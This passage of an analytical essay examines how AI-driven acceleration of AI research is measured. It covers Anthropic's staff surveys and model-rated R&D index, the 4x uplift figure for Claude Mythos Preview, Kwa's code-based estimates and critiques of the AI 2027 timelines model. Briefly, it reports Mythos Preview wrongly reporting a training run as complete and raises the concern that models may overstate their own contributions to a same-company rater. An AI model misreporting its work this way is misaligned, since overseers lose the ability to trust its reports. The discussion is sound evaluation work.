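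Anthropic also relied on staff testimony to judge the second condition, a doubling of the pace. Its internal index of model capabilities had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who said that earlier models had not helped them significantly, and it attributed the acceleration to human research. It calls this testimony its most direct evidence and the evidence it is least able to support in public.

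Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims creates some selection bias, which is the same problem as recontacting only the staff who said yes.

### Letting models do the rating

In September 2026, Anthropic published results from an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. For the index, Anthropic's own models rate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

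The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, while the surveys measured whether staff thought it could replace a researcher. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still be unable to replace any employee, if every job included parts it couldn't do. A 26% share also doesn't mean that research is going 26% faster, because the work Claude leads may be easier or less valuable than the rest.

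An automated rater can apply one definition to far more work than 16 colleagues can, and it doesn't need a follow-up message when its answer is unwelcome. The low figure for February also means that if the rater had always wrongly credited Claude with a fixed share of the work, that share could not have been more than 1%, so a constant error can't explain the rise to 26%. An error that grew over the same months could explain part of it, for instance if newer versions of Claude described their own contributions more persuasively.

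A model used as a rater may also share the blind spots of the model it rates if both come from the same company. In the tutorial example, Mythos Preview mistook a training run's target for its progress and reported the run as complete. A similar model reading that report might miss the error. Anthropic raised a related concern in the Opus 4.6 card after using the model to debug the software that tested it, although the company didn't think this had created a significant risk. People could check the index by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the human and model ratings agreed.

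## The fourfold productivity figure for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and their average answer was about 4x. This could be a sign that full automation of AI research is close, or that enthusiastic employees overrated a new tool.

### What the staff reported

Anthropic reports the result in one paragraph of its April 2026 system card. It surveyed technical staff on the uplift they experienced "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The paragraph doesn't include the question's wording or the number of respondents. METR (2026) describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it was separate from the survey of 18 people about whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

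The 4x figure compares working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI at all, so it does not measure the gain from switching from Opus 4.6. Each respondent had to imagine doing the job without AI. The developers METR studied misjudged that comparison even while they were still doing half of their tasks without AI.

"Productivity uplift" can also mean several things. In his reply to the figure for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes between three kinds of multiplier, among others:

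- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI, which he calls serial labor acceleration
- how many times larger the company would have to be
- how much longer last week's work would have taken

A company gains much less from quadrupling its staff than from having its existing staff work four times as fast, because extra people have to coordinate and some jobs can't be split. The last multiplier can be much higher than the first, as in Greenblatt's example of the ten minor charts. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys have the last multiplier in mind and therefore overestimate their gains.

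### Four ways to average the answers

Anthropic had also collected productivity estimates from the 16 people it surveyed about Opus 4.6. In the LessWrong discussion of Redwood Research's post, a reader quotes the results as gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A 100% gain means 2x productivity, so the estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x and a median of 2x. If only one person answered 8x, the other 15 averaged about 2.2x.

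The 4x figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, while the earlier 2.52x figure is an arithmetic mean, which is always at least as high. Dividing 4 by 2.52 gives a 59% rise, which is therefore too low. Given the lowest answer, the highest answer and the mean, the geometric mean of the 16 answers behind the 2.52x figure can't have been above about 2.3x, so the like-for-like rise was at least 70%. It is unclear how much of this rise came from the better model, because Anthropic picked the 16 people for the earlier survey but polled a much larger group on Slack for the 4x figure.

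An example with three hypothetical colleagues shows how much the choice of average matters. Their answers are 1.3x, 2x and 8x, the lowest, middle and highest values from the Opus 4.6 survey.

| Average | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.8x | If all three produced the same amount without AI, how much more do they produce in total with it? |
| Geometric mean | 2.75x | What single factor, multiplied by itself three times, gives the same product as the three answers? |
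| Harmonic mean | 2.15x | If all three have the same amount of work to finish, by what factor do their total hours fall? |
| Median | 2x | What does the person in the middle report? |

The harmonic mean gives the overall speedup when each colleague has a job that takes a week without AI. With AI, the three jobs take 1/1.3 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.39 weeks instead of three. If the colleague who answered 8x had answered 80x, the arithmetic mean would rise to 27.8x and the geometric mean to 5.9x, but the harmonic mean would rise only to 2.3x and the median wouldn't change.

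The geometric mean is a sensible way to combine guesses about a multiplier, because an answer that is double the true value cancels out one that is half of it. But it doesn't measure the staff's extra output or the hours they saved. Suppose the Slack answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them between 2x and 8x. With a geometric mean of 4x, the arithmetic mean would be about 5.1x and the harmonic mean about 3.1x. All three means assume that each person's answer is right.

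### From 4x for a person to less than 2x for the company

A researcher who answers 4x may be thinking mostly about her coding. If coding used to take half her time and AI makes it four times faster, a week's work now takes 0.5 / 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of a week. That is an uplift of 1 / 0.625, or 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, her uplift would be only 2x.

This mistake is easy to make with a new model. One reader in the LessWrong discussion noticed that people who have just received one tend to think of the slow tasks it sped up before they think of the tasks that now hold them up. The same reader argued that speeding up most of a company's employees also achieves little if everyone is waiting for a step that AI hasn't improved. Greenblatt agreed in principle but doubted that this was the main reason the company's uplift was below 4x. Another reader pointed out that a company can move people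 and money to the slow steps.

Anthropic's explanation is that research also needs computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It combined the 4x figure with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than 2x. It added that reaching 2x this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

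Those two statements are enough for a rough reconstruction. If progress equals uplift raised to some fixed power e, and an uplift of 40x gives 2x progress, then

40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

"Below 2×" would therefore mean about 1.3x. This fits an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in the LessWrong discussion. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, he put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. Raising the Opus 4.6 survey's mean of 2.52x to the same power gives 1.19x.

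Anthropic also argues that the productivity gains hadn't led to major discoveries. Staff claimed several in the first weeks of internal use, but these looked less significant when Anthropic followed them up. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the full timeline.

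The timing of these claims casts some doubt on the 4x figure. Staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Kwa dates the productivity survey to March, so they answered it within about five weeks of getting the model. Around the same time, their colleagues were making claims about the model that later turned out to be overstated. Anthropic followed up those claims but reports no similar check on the productivity answers. It also doesn't describe the claims or say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how overstated they were.

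### What a true 4x would mean for Greenblatt

Greenblatt worked out how his forecast would change under the most demanding reading of the figure, a serial labor acceleration of 4x. One of his milestones was Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median for that milestone would move from 4 years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI R&D parity from 5 years away to about 2.5.

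Almost all of this change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from now on. His timelines did already assume that Anthropic uses AI, as one reader objected, but they assumed that it helped much less.

Greenblatt said in advance how a particular observation would change his forecast dates, which forecasters rarely do, but he doesn't show how he got to 1.3 years.

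He thought a true 4x very unlikely. He estimated about 1.55x, compared with about 1.3x for Opus 4.5, and believed that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would give estimates closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He says he had talked to employees and used the model himself, but readers can't check either claim.

The gap between 4x and 1.55x is a factor of 2.6. Exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain it, since METR's developers overstated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5. The staff may also have been answering a question about speed while Greenblatt was estimating something closer to value. In METR's own survey, the median answer about speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median answers about value. Multiplied together, the two effects give a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, enough to cover the gap. Honest staff could therefore have answered 4x even if Greenblatt's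 1.55x was right, though this doesn't show that it was.

Greenblatt also disputes how Anthropic got from uplift to progress. He assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to serial labor acceleration to the power 0.55 and computing power for experiments to the power 0.45, and that better algorithms drive about two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs driving the rest. For an acceleration of 4x with no extra computing power, this gives

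algorithmic progress = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

AI progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

By this formula, progress would double at an acceleration of about 5.3x, whereas Anthropic's statement implies that doubling would take 40x. Greenblatt is unsure of the constants and considers powers between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a power of 0.3, an acceleration of 4x would speed up progress by only 1.3x, as in the reconstruction of Anthropic's view. So Greenblatt and Anthropic could agree on every survey answer and still disagree about whether the company was close to its threshold of doubling the pace of progress.

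METR's November assessment allows a rough test of the two views. METR attributed about 80% of the doubling in pace to Anthropic's use of its own AI, a contribution of about 1.8x. That would require an uplift of more than 20x under the reconstructed Anthropic formula, well above the 12x at the top of some staff polls, but only about 4.2x under Greenblatt's. This suggests that Anthropic's April estimate was too reassuring. However, METR's plausible range went down to a speed-up of 1.3x, which would require an uplift of only about 3x under Anthropic's formula.

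Greenblatt made a smaller objection to another of Anthropic's arguments, which was that even if AI did cause the recent acceleration, the models responsible were older than Mythos Preview. He thinks this supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### The measurements he asks for

Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. If the company considered the survey a quick exercise with little meaning, he wanted it to say so or leave the result out. He also asked for the views of named leaders such as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, with precise definitions and reasons. Ideally, he wanted an outside group to run the surveys and interviews the same way at every AI company. He later thanked Anthropic for releasing more information about the survey in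 its system card for Opus 4.7.

He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting than from an unbiased sample. Such employees would probably misread the question less often, but many of them may have read the same essays, including his, so their agreement with him would be weak evidence. METR suggests surveying managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they are closer to decisions about how much to spend on AI. It would also like to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, which would show whether their staff report higher gains than other technical workers when asked the same questions.

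Greenblatt would shorten his timelines if good measurements showed that the uplift was much higher than he thinks. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it proved much lower.

### Estimating the uplift from code

Kwa's July 2026 note estimates the same quantity as Greenblatt, but from output instead of opinions. His simplest formula converts Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into an uplift of √8, or 2.83x, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. That half is roughly the median of the values people told him they found reasonable. The formula also assumes that AI helps only with coding.

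The formula is one of a family that economists call production functions. Each calculates the value of the research from the amount of code and the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The functions differ in how well one kind of work can replace the other. Kwa tried a range of them, always assuming that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

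| How well code can replace other work | Speed of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

In the top row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time on the other work instead of 50%, and get 1.66 times as much of it done. With less time for coding, they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding 23 times faster. Choosing a production function is much like choosing how to average the multiples for code and other work. The top row's function takes the harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66, which is 2.75, and the middle row's takes the geometric mean of 8 and 1, which is 2.83.

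The results are close partly by luck. Kwa shows that the choice of function matters least when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, and Anthropic's output grew eightfold. If it had grown 50-fold, the same three functions would have given 3.7x, 7.1x and 13.5x.

Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. For example, if half of coding time used to go on unimportant code, he finds that AI must have sped up that half by about 23x and the important half by only 2.8x to produce eight times as much code overall. The researcher's uplift is then 2.49x. Across the splits he considers plausible, the uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

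### Kwa's doubts

All of these results are above 2x, but Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the truth might be lower.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, finished changes had an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when developers could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x and the researcher's uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

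Some of the code may also be barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. A rational researcher would still get some value from such code, because otherwise she would spend her time on something else.

But researchers may not allocate their time this rationally. Programming with AI can be fun, and people may do more of it than their research needs. This is the most serious of the three doubts, because every version of the model bases its estimate of the value of code on the time people choose to spend on it. Kwa argues that a strict bottleneck outside coding would have kept code output from more than doubling. A reader of the forum copy of his note points out that this argument works only if people reallocate their time optimally. If code takes almost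 no effort to produce and people write it for its own sake, output can grow eightfold while research barely speeds up.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agreed that 2x was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too much on one measure. Rush raised the possibility that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value, which would leave perhaps 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives √2.5, or about 1.6x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Rush's discounts are too large.

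Kwa also thinks the uplift could be higher than his central estimate of 2.5x, since AI probably helps with more than code. If AI made the other half of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, 2.83x would become 3.22x. To reach the 4x that staff reported, AI would have to double the speed of the rest of their work, even if all of the extra code were useful. This seems unlikely for Mythos Preview, because staff listed judgement and checking results among its main weaknesses. In June 2026, Anthropic still placed the later Mythos 5 well below its human engineers in automated AI research and development.

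### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat the observations behind any of these estimates, because the survey answers, the conversations with employees and the code are all private. The estimates do differ in how much of the calculation readers can redo. The system card names the type of average used for the 4x figure but doesn't give the survey question or the answers. Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached 1.55x, but his formula for turning uplift into progress is public, so readers can try other constants in it.

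Kwa's calculation is the easiest to redo, since a reader who believes half the new code is worthless can halve the 8x and work through the remaining steps. He discloses that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. Anthropic could settle some doubts without revealing its code. It could publish the share of time researchers now spend coding, which would show how far code can replace other work. It could also ask engineers to rate the usefulness of a random sample of old and new changes without telling them which were which.

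A company could also analyse the records of its agents' work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analysis compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The author believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower, and treats the time savings as a soft upper bound on it. An outside group with access to the transcripts could check the model's estimates by having engineers make their own for a random sample of tasks, whereas a Slack poll leaves no comparable record to re-examine.

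Kwa also makes a forecast that others can roughly score. He guesses that AI will double the overall pace of Anthropic's research when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5x, and that the doubling could happen within a year or so. His 3.5x is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3x because he leaves out progress from larger training runs. METR's November estimate suggests that the doubling could come well within Kwa's year, although it covers only well-specified tasks, where AI helps most.

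## The dispute over hand-set numbers in the AI 2027 timelines model

Kwa's estimate uses one formula and a few inputs, and readers can change any of the inputs. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* has many more inputs, most of them set by judgement. Its code was released, so outsiders could rerun the model, find mistakes and work out which inputs produced the forecast date. Outsiders also argued about why those inputs were chosen.

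In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years of AI that held up well enough for OpenAI to hire him. *Introducing AI 2027* says that he left the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a RAND forecasting competition, and Nikola Jurkovic wrote its timelines supplement with FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

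### Two methods and their inputs

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This AI could do the coding tasks of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and the company could run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The second starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a METR set of AI research tasks, and adds months for what the benchmark leaves out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Each forecaster then gave an all-things-considered forecast, which used judgement to adjust for factors outside the models. The table shows medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

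| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the final medians is 2027, though 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models. The medians are later because the distributions have long tails.

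The first method's main inputs were these:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, weighing measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get faster even without help from AI | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% | Judgement |
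| How much shorter each doubling is in that case | 10% | Judgement, with no range |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, guided by price trends |

Only the first row is a plain measurement. The second method depends even more on judgement. For example, Jurkovic estimated that AI would need 3 months of progress at the 2024 rate to go from working with ready-made tests to working without them, while Lifland estimated 6 months and FutureSearch about 18.

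### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He objected most to the curve on which doublings get faster, which he and the authors call superexponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is a fraction a shorter than the last, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

The total never exceeds T / a, however large n gets. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that limit is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about January 2029, regardless of its starting length or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

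The next table applies the formula to different starting points and requirements, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. It leaves out the extra months for speed and cost, and any acceleration from AI doing AI research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
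| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the forecast date by over 13 years on the ordinary exponential curve, but by only 8 months on the superexponential one. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the AI 2027 simulation and still got a most likely date in 2026. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the model overall but agrees that this result shows something was wrong with it. He thinks the acceleration should start only once AI can do tasks that take at least several minutes.

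Peter Johnson, another critic who reran the code, pointed out that the model accelerates progress a second time, because it assumes on every curve, including the one labelled exponential, that AI will speed up AI research. He thought only these two accelerations meaningfully affected the headline result.

That is too strong, because T also matters. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, raising T from 2.5 to 9 months, its stated range, lengthens the forecast on the superexponential curve from 20 months to 74. Raising a from 5% to 15% shortens it from 51 months to 28. METR's data give some guidance on T, but the 10% used for a has no comparable support, and titotal complained that AI 2027 neither explained it nor gave it a range.

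The probability assigned to this curve matters too. If all of Lifland's superexponential runs, 45% of the total, finish before any others, the median is reached when another 5% of all runs have finished. Those are the fastest 11% of the exponential runs, which also make up 45% of the total. One commenter noticed that, oddly, more uncertainty about the exponential curve would make the median earlier, because the curve's fastest runs would be faster.

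The authors had reason to expect some acceleration, since horizons had recently been doubling faster and an AI that can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one. titotal replied that an amateur can often do a week's job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job takes someone with years of experience. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which exponential growth could never reach. They now think they should have put the chance of a superexponential curve above 45%.

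Even if that argument is right, it shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, not that it does so at 15 minutes or by 10% per doubling. The existing data can't determine either number. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. He also drew six curves, each with plausible arguments for it, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

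### Mistakes that outsiders found

titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 to see what it implied about the past. It implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 when the authors had intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this brought the median forward by about nine months.

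He also found that the explanation of the second method didn't match the code. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and shown that it predicted top human performance in 2026. Instead of this fit, the simulation used dates the forecasters had set by hand, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said the fit had informed these dates but agreed that the text should have made the adjustment clear.

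A widely shared graph of the predicted time horizon did not come from any version of the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Kokotajlo explained that running the model would have taken more time and that the approximation seemed good enough given the uncertainty. Lifland apologised for the graph.

One of titotal's weaker objections was that the authors had guessed the highest possible RE-Bench score. He showed that if the ceiling is fitted to the data instead, AI is already close to the maximum. Lifland replied that the fitted ceiling must be wrong, because the benchmark's reference solutions already score about twice as high. In this case, judgement gave a better ceiling than the automatic fit.

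Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The changes the two critics prompted, and a few smaller ones the authors made on their own, moved the first method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model.

### Inputs that nobody can reproduce

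Johnson argued that because the inputs came from intuition or verbal argument, nobody could reproduce them and readers couldn't see the authors' intent. Readers can get Lifland's date by entering 10% in the code, but they can't derive the 10% from METR's data.

Lifland answered that forecasting AGI is important, and that no forecast can account for all the major factors without some intuitive inputs. He argued that publishing a model shows readers more of the reasoning than a vague justification would, and lets them criticise it. Johnson did not object to publishing such models, but wanted the authors to present theirs as an exercise in exploring assumptions.

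Lifland is right that forecasters can't avoid intuitive inputs, and the discovery of the bug shows that publishing a model lets others find errors in it. But checking the arithmetic doesn't help a reader understand why a forecaster chose 3 months and not 18.

FutureSearch estimated the same list of gaps, which is the closest thing to a repeat of the judgements. Each party's central estimates add up to about 33 months of progress for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, praises the other authors' forecasts but explains that his FutureSearch team still expected superhuman coding later. The three totals differ by a factor of more than two, even though the forecasters were all capable and used the same definitions and much of the same evidence. They also worked on the same document, so fully independent forecasters might have differed by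 more.

### Drawing the curve by hand

Thane, the LessWrong writer who is sceptical of elaborate AI set-ups, raised a related objection. He had the impression, which he admitted was uncharitable, that the authors had tuned the free inputs to support their intuitions. He thought a forecaster "might as well draw the graph by hand" if the curve is very sensitive to its inputs and the forecaster picks whichever values feel right.

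In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger Dynomight suggests sketching many plausible continuations of a trend and reading the forecast off the sketches. A sketch makes it obvious that the forecast is a judgement, but it can't show that two of the forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent, which titotal's backwards run did.

Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had changed the authors' minds, and that his own timelines had become shorter and then somewhat longer, while Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 in significant part because of the model.

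If the authors would have adjusted the model's inputs until it gave a date near 2027 whatever the truth, that date is just as probable if AGI is far away as if it is near. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the model adds nothing to what readers already knew from the authors' opinions. A model is more informative if its results can surprise its authors. Lifland's final median of 2030 was two or three years later than either of his models' medians, which suggests he wasn't tuning them to match his own view. He could still have been tuning them towards the scenario's date without realising it.

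Thane gave some weight to the authors' intuitions because they had a good record of predicting AI. But he regarded expert intuition as completely different evidence from a straightforward extrapolation, and felt the presentation blurred the two. He also rejected the defence that the model was the least bad one available. Mowshowitz agreed with Thane that a model must meet some minimum standard to be useful, but thought this one did.

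Another commenter read the model as a plausibility check. In this view, the authors already believed that AGI might come soon, wrote a concrete story and then checked that it didn't require a huge break from existing trends. Kokotajlo's account of the project fits this reading. The team first set the date at 2027 because it was his median, which he based on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of the second method. They then worked on the story and the research side by side for months.

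A plausibility check is informative only if it can fail, and Thane doubted that this one could, given the freedom to choose a curve. A simpler check, which compares the required doubling time with METR's measured trend, can fail. To grow from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months by December 2027, horizons would have to double every 3.3 months on average. METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024, which would meet that requirement in early 2028, so 2027 narrowly fails unless progress speeds up a little. To meet Lifland's requirement of ten years by the same date, horizons would have to double every two months, which is much faster than METR's trend.

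### What belonged at the front

Johnson also thought that the most influential assumptions should have come first, along with a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how much the output changes. He thought that a forecaster who ran such an analysis, and wasn't already committed to a date around 2027, would probably have stressed how much the two accelerations mattered. He later apologised for seeming to make claims about Lifland's state of mind.

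Lifland accepted that the superexponential curve deserved more prominence, but said he hadn't meant to hide it. It appeared in the table of inputs and in an expandable box in the scenario. In May 2025, he added an appendix on its importance and a revised model, which replaced the single 10% figure with a range and in which the acceleration often started later. He thought a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and reached similar conclusions about whether AGI by 2027 was plausible. Johnson disagreed, based on his own tests.

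By Lifland's figures, the revised models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He wrote that the probability would be much lower, but still above 10%, for someone confident that there is no built-in acceleration. The summary should have included both figures, because removing that assumption may cut the probability by more than half yet still leave a risk that many people would want to plan for.

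Lifland hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer about the hand-set inputs because it might lead some readers to dismiss a model he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the top of the page saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Forty or fifty

A commenter called Anthony objected to the precision of the inputs. If a forecaster choosing the median for an input had no better reason for 40 than for 50, Anthony would report the whole range from 40 to 50 instead of picking one value. He still thought forecasters could rule some values out, such as a median of 2060 for AGI, which he considered unreasonable given how fast AI was progressing.

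If there is no reason to prefer 10% over 5% or 15% for how much shorter each doubling is than the last, then Lifland's ten-year requirement gives a range of central dates on the superexponential curve, from about August 2027 to July 2029. A wide probability distribution, by contrast, still has a single median. Lifland agreed that nobody could pin down the inputs precisely, but didn't think this made the model less valuable. Anthony replied that publishing precise distributions for illustration could then mislead readers.

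There is some evidence from other fields that precision helps. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to coarser scales, such as the verbal categories intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy, so their fine distinctions contained information.

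It is doubtful whether this applies to AGI. The forecasters in that study answered many questions, most of which resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting superhuman coders. Another commenter argued that some events are more unprecedented than others, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual ones. Anthony replied that nobody knows how far that success extends.

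Rounding probably matters less than either side implies. A common measure of accuracy is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the right probability is p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is worse by (q − p)^2. Suppose Greenblatt had rounded his 26% to 30%. If 26% was right, rounding would have worsened his expected score by 0.0016, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. If the right figure was 40%, rounding would have improved his expected score.

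Friedman and colleagues also tested rounded forecasts rather than ranges. A range such as 10% to 40% is more honest when the forecaster can't choose a single number, but it is harder to score and to act on. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Whatever they decide, they implicitly assume something about when AGI will arrive.

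titotal's advice was to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and not to base life decisions on such a model. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* praises his technical work but considers him far more confident in his philosophical conclusions than in his technical ones. His advice is sensible where a robust plan exists, but for the law student both options could turn out badly.

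### Suspicion in both directions

Critics have made the same accusation against longer forecasts. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report put the median for transformative AI around 2050. A commenter on a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that social pressure and prevailing opinion had more or less fixed that conclusion in advance. The commenter suspected that if Cotra had estimated the speed of algorithmic progress correctly, she would have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Cotra later shortened her timelines as opinion around her moved the same way, and she attributed the change mainly to thinking and talking to people rather than to events.

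Alexander had considered this theory and came to believe it less. He noted that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a different value. The commenter answered that Cotra's later update changed about five things, which suggests that she had other inputs to adjust. The commenter also conceded that such a theory is worryingly hard to disprove, and that Cotra's update came before ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more.

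Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders faced blunter criticism for a 2023 paper in which they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. They multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, each supposedly estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. For instance, assuming someone had invented the necessary algorithms, they put the chance that AGI learns faster than people at 40% and the chance that it becomes cheap enough at 16%. Multiplying these two estimates alone gives 6.4%, while 80% and 60% would give 48%.

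One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought these estimates were so low that the authors seemed to have started from their conclusion and worked backwards. Another replied that nobody could know this, since people with very different views of the field might honestly give such numbers. One of the paper's authors had said that he already knew about the danger of multiplying too many low probabilities. People can know about a bias and still have it, but disagreeing with someone's estimate doesn't show that they were biased.

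Accusers on both sides point out that the inputs are uncertain and favour what the author seems to believe. But a sincere belief about how fast AI is progressing could also lead an author to choose such inputs.

### Telling motive from disagreement

Readers can settle disputes over specific inputs or errors without knowing anyone's motives. Kokotajlo took this more productive approach to Sanders's forecast, which assumed that running a transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. He told Sanders he thought this was far too high, and the two had what he calls a productive exchange. Lifland and Kokotajlo also mention a takeoff model by Davidson, in which correcting an error moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030.

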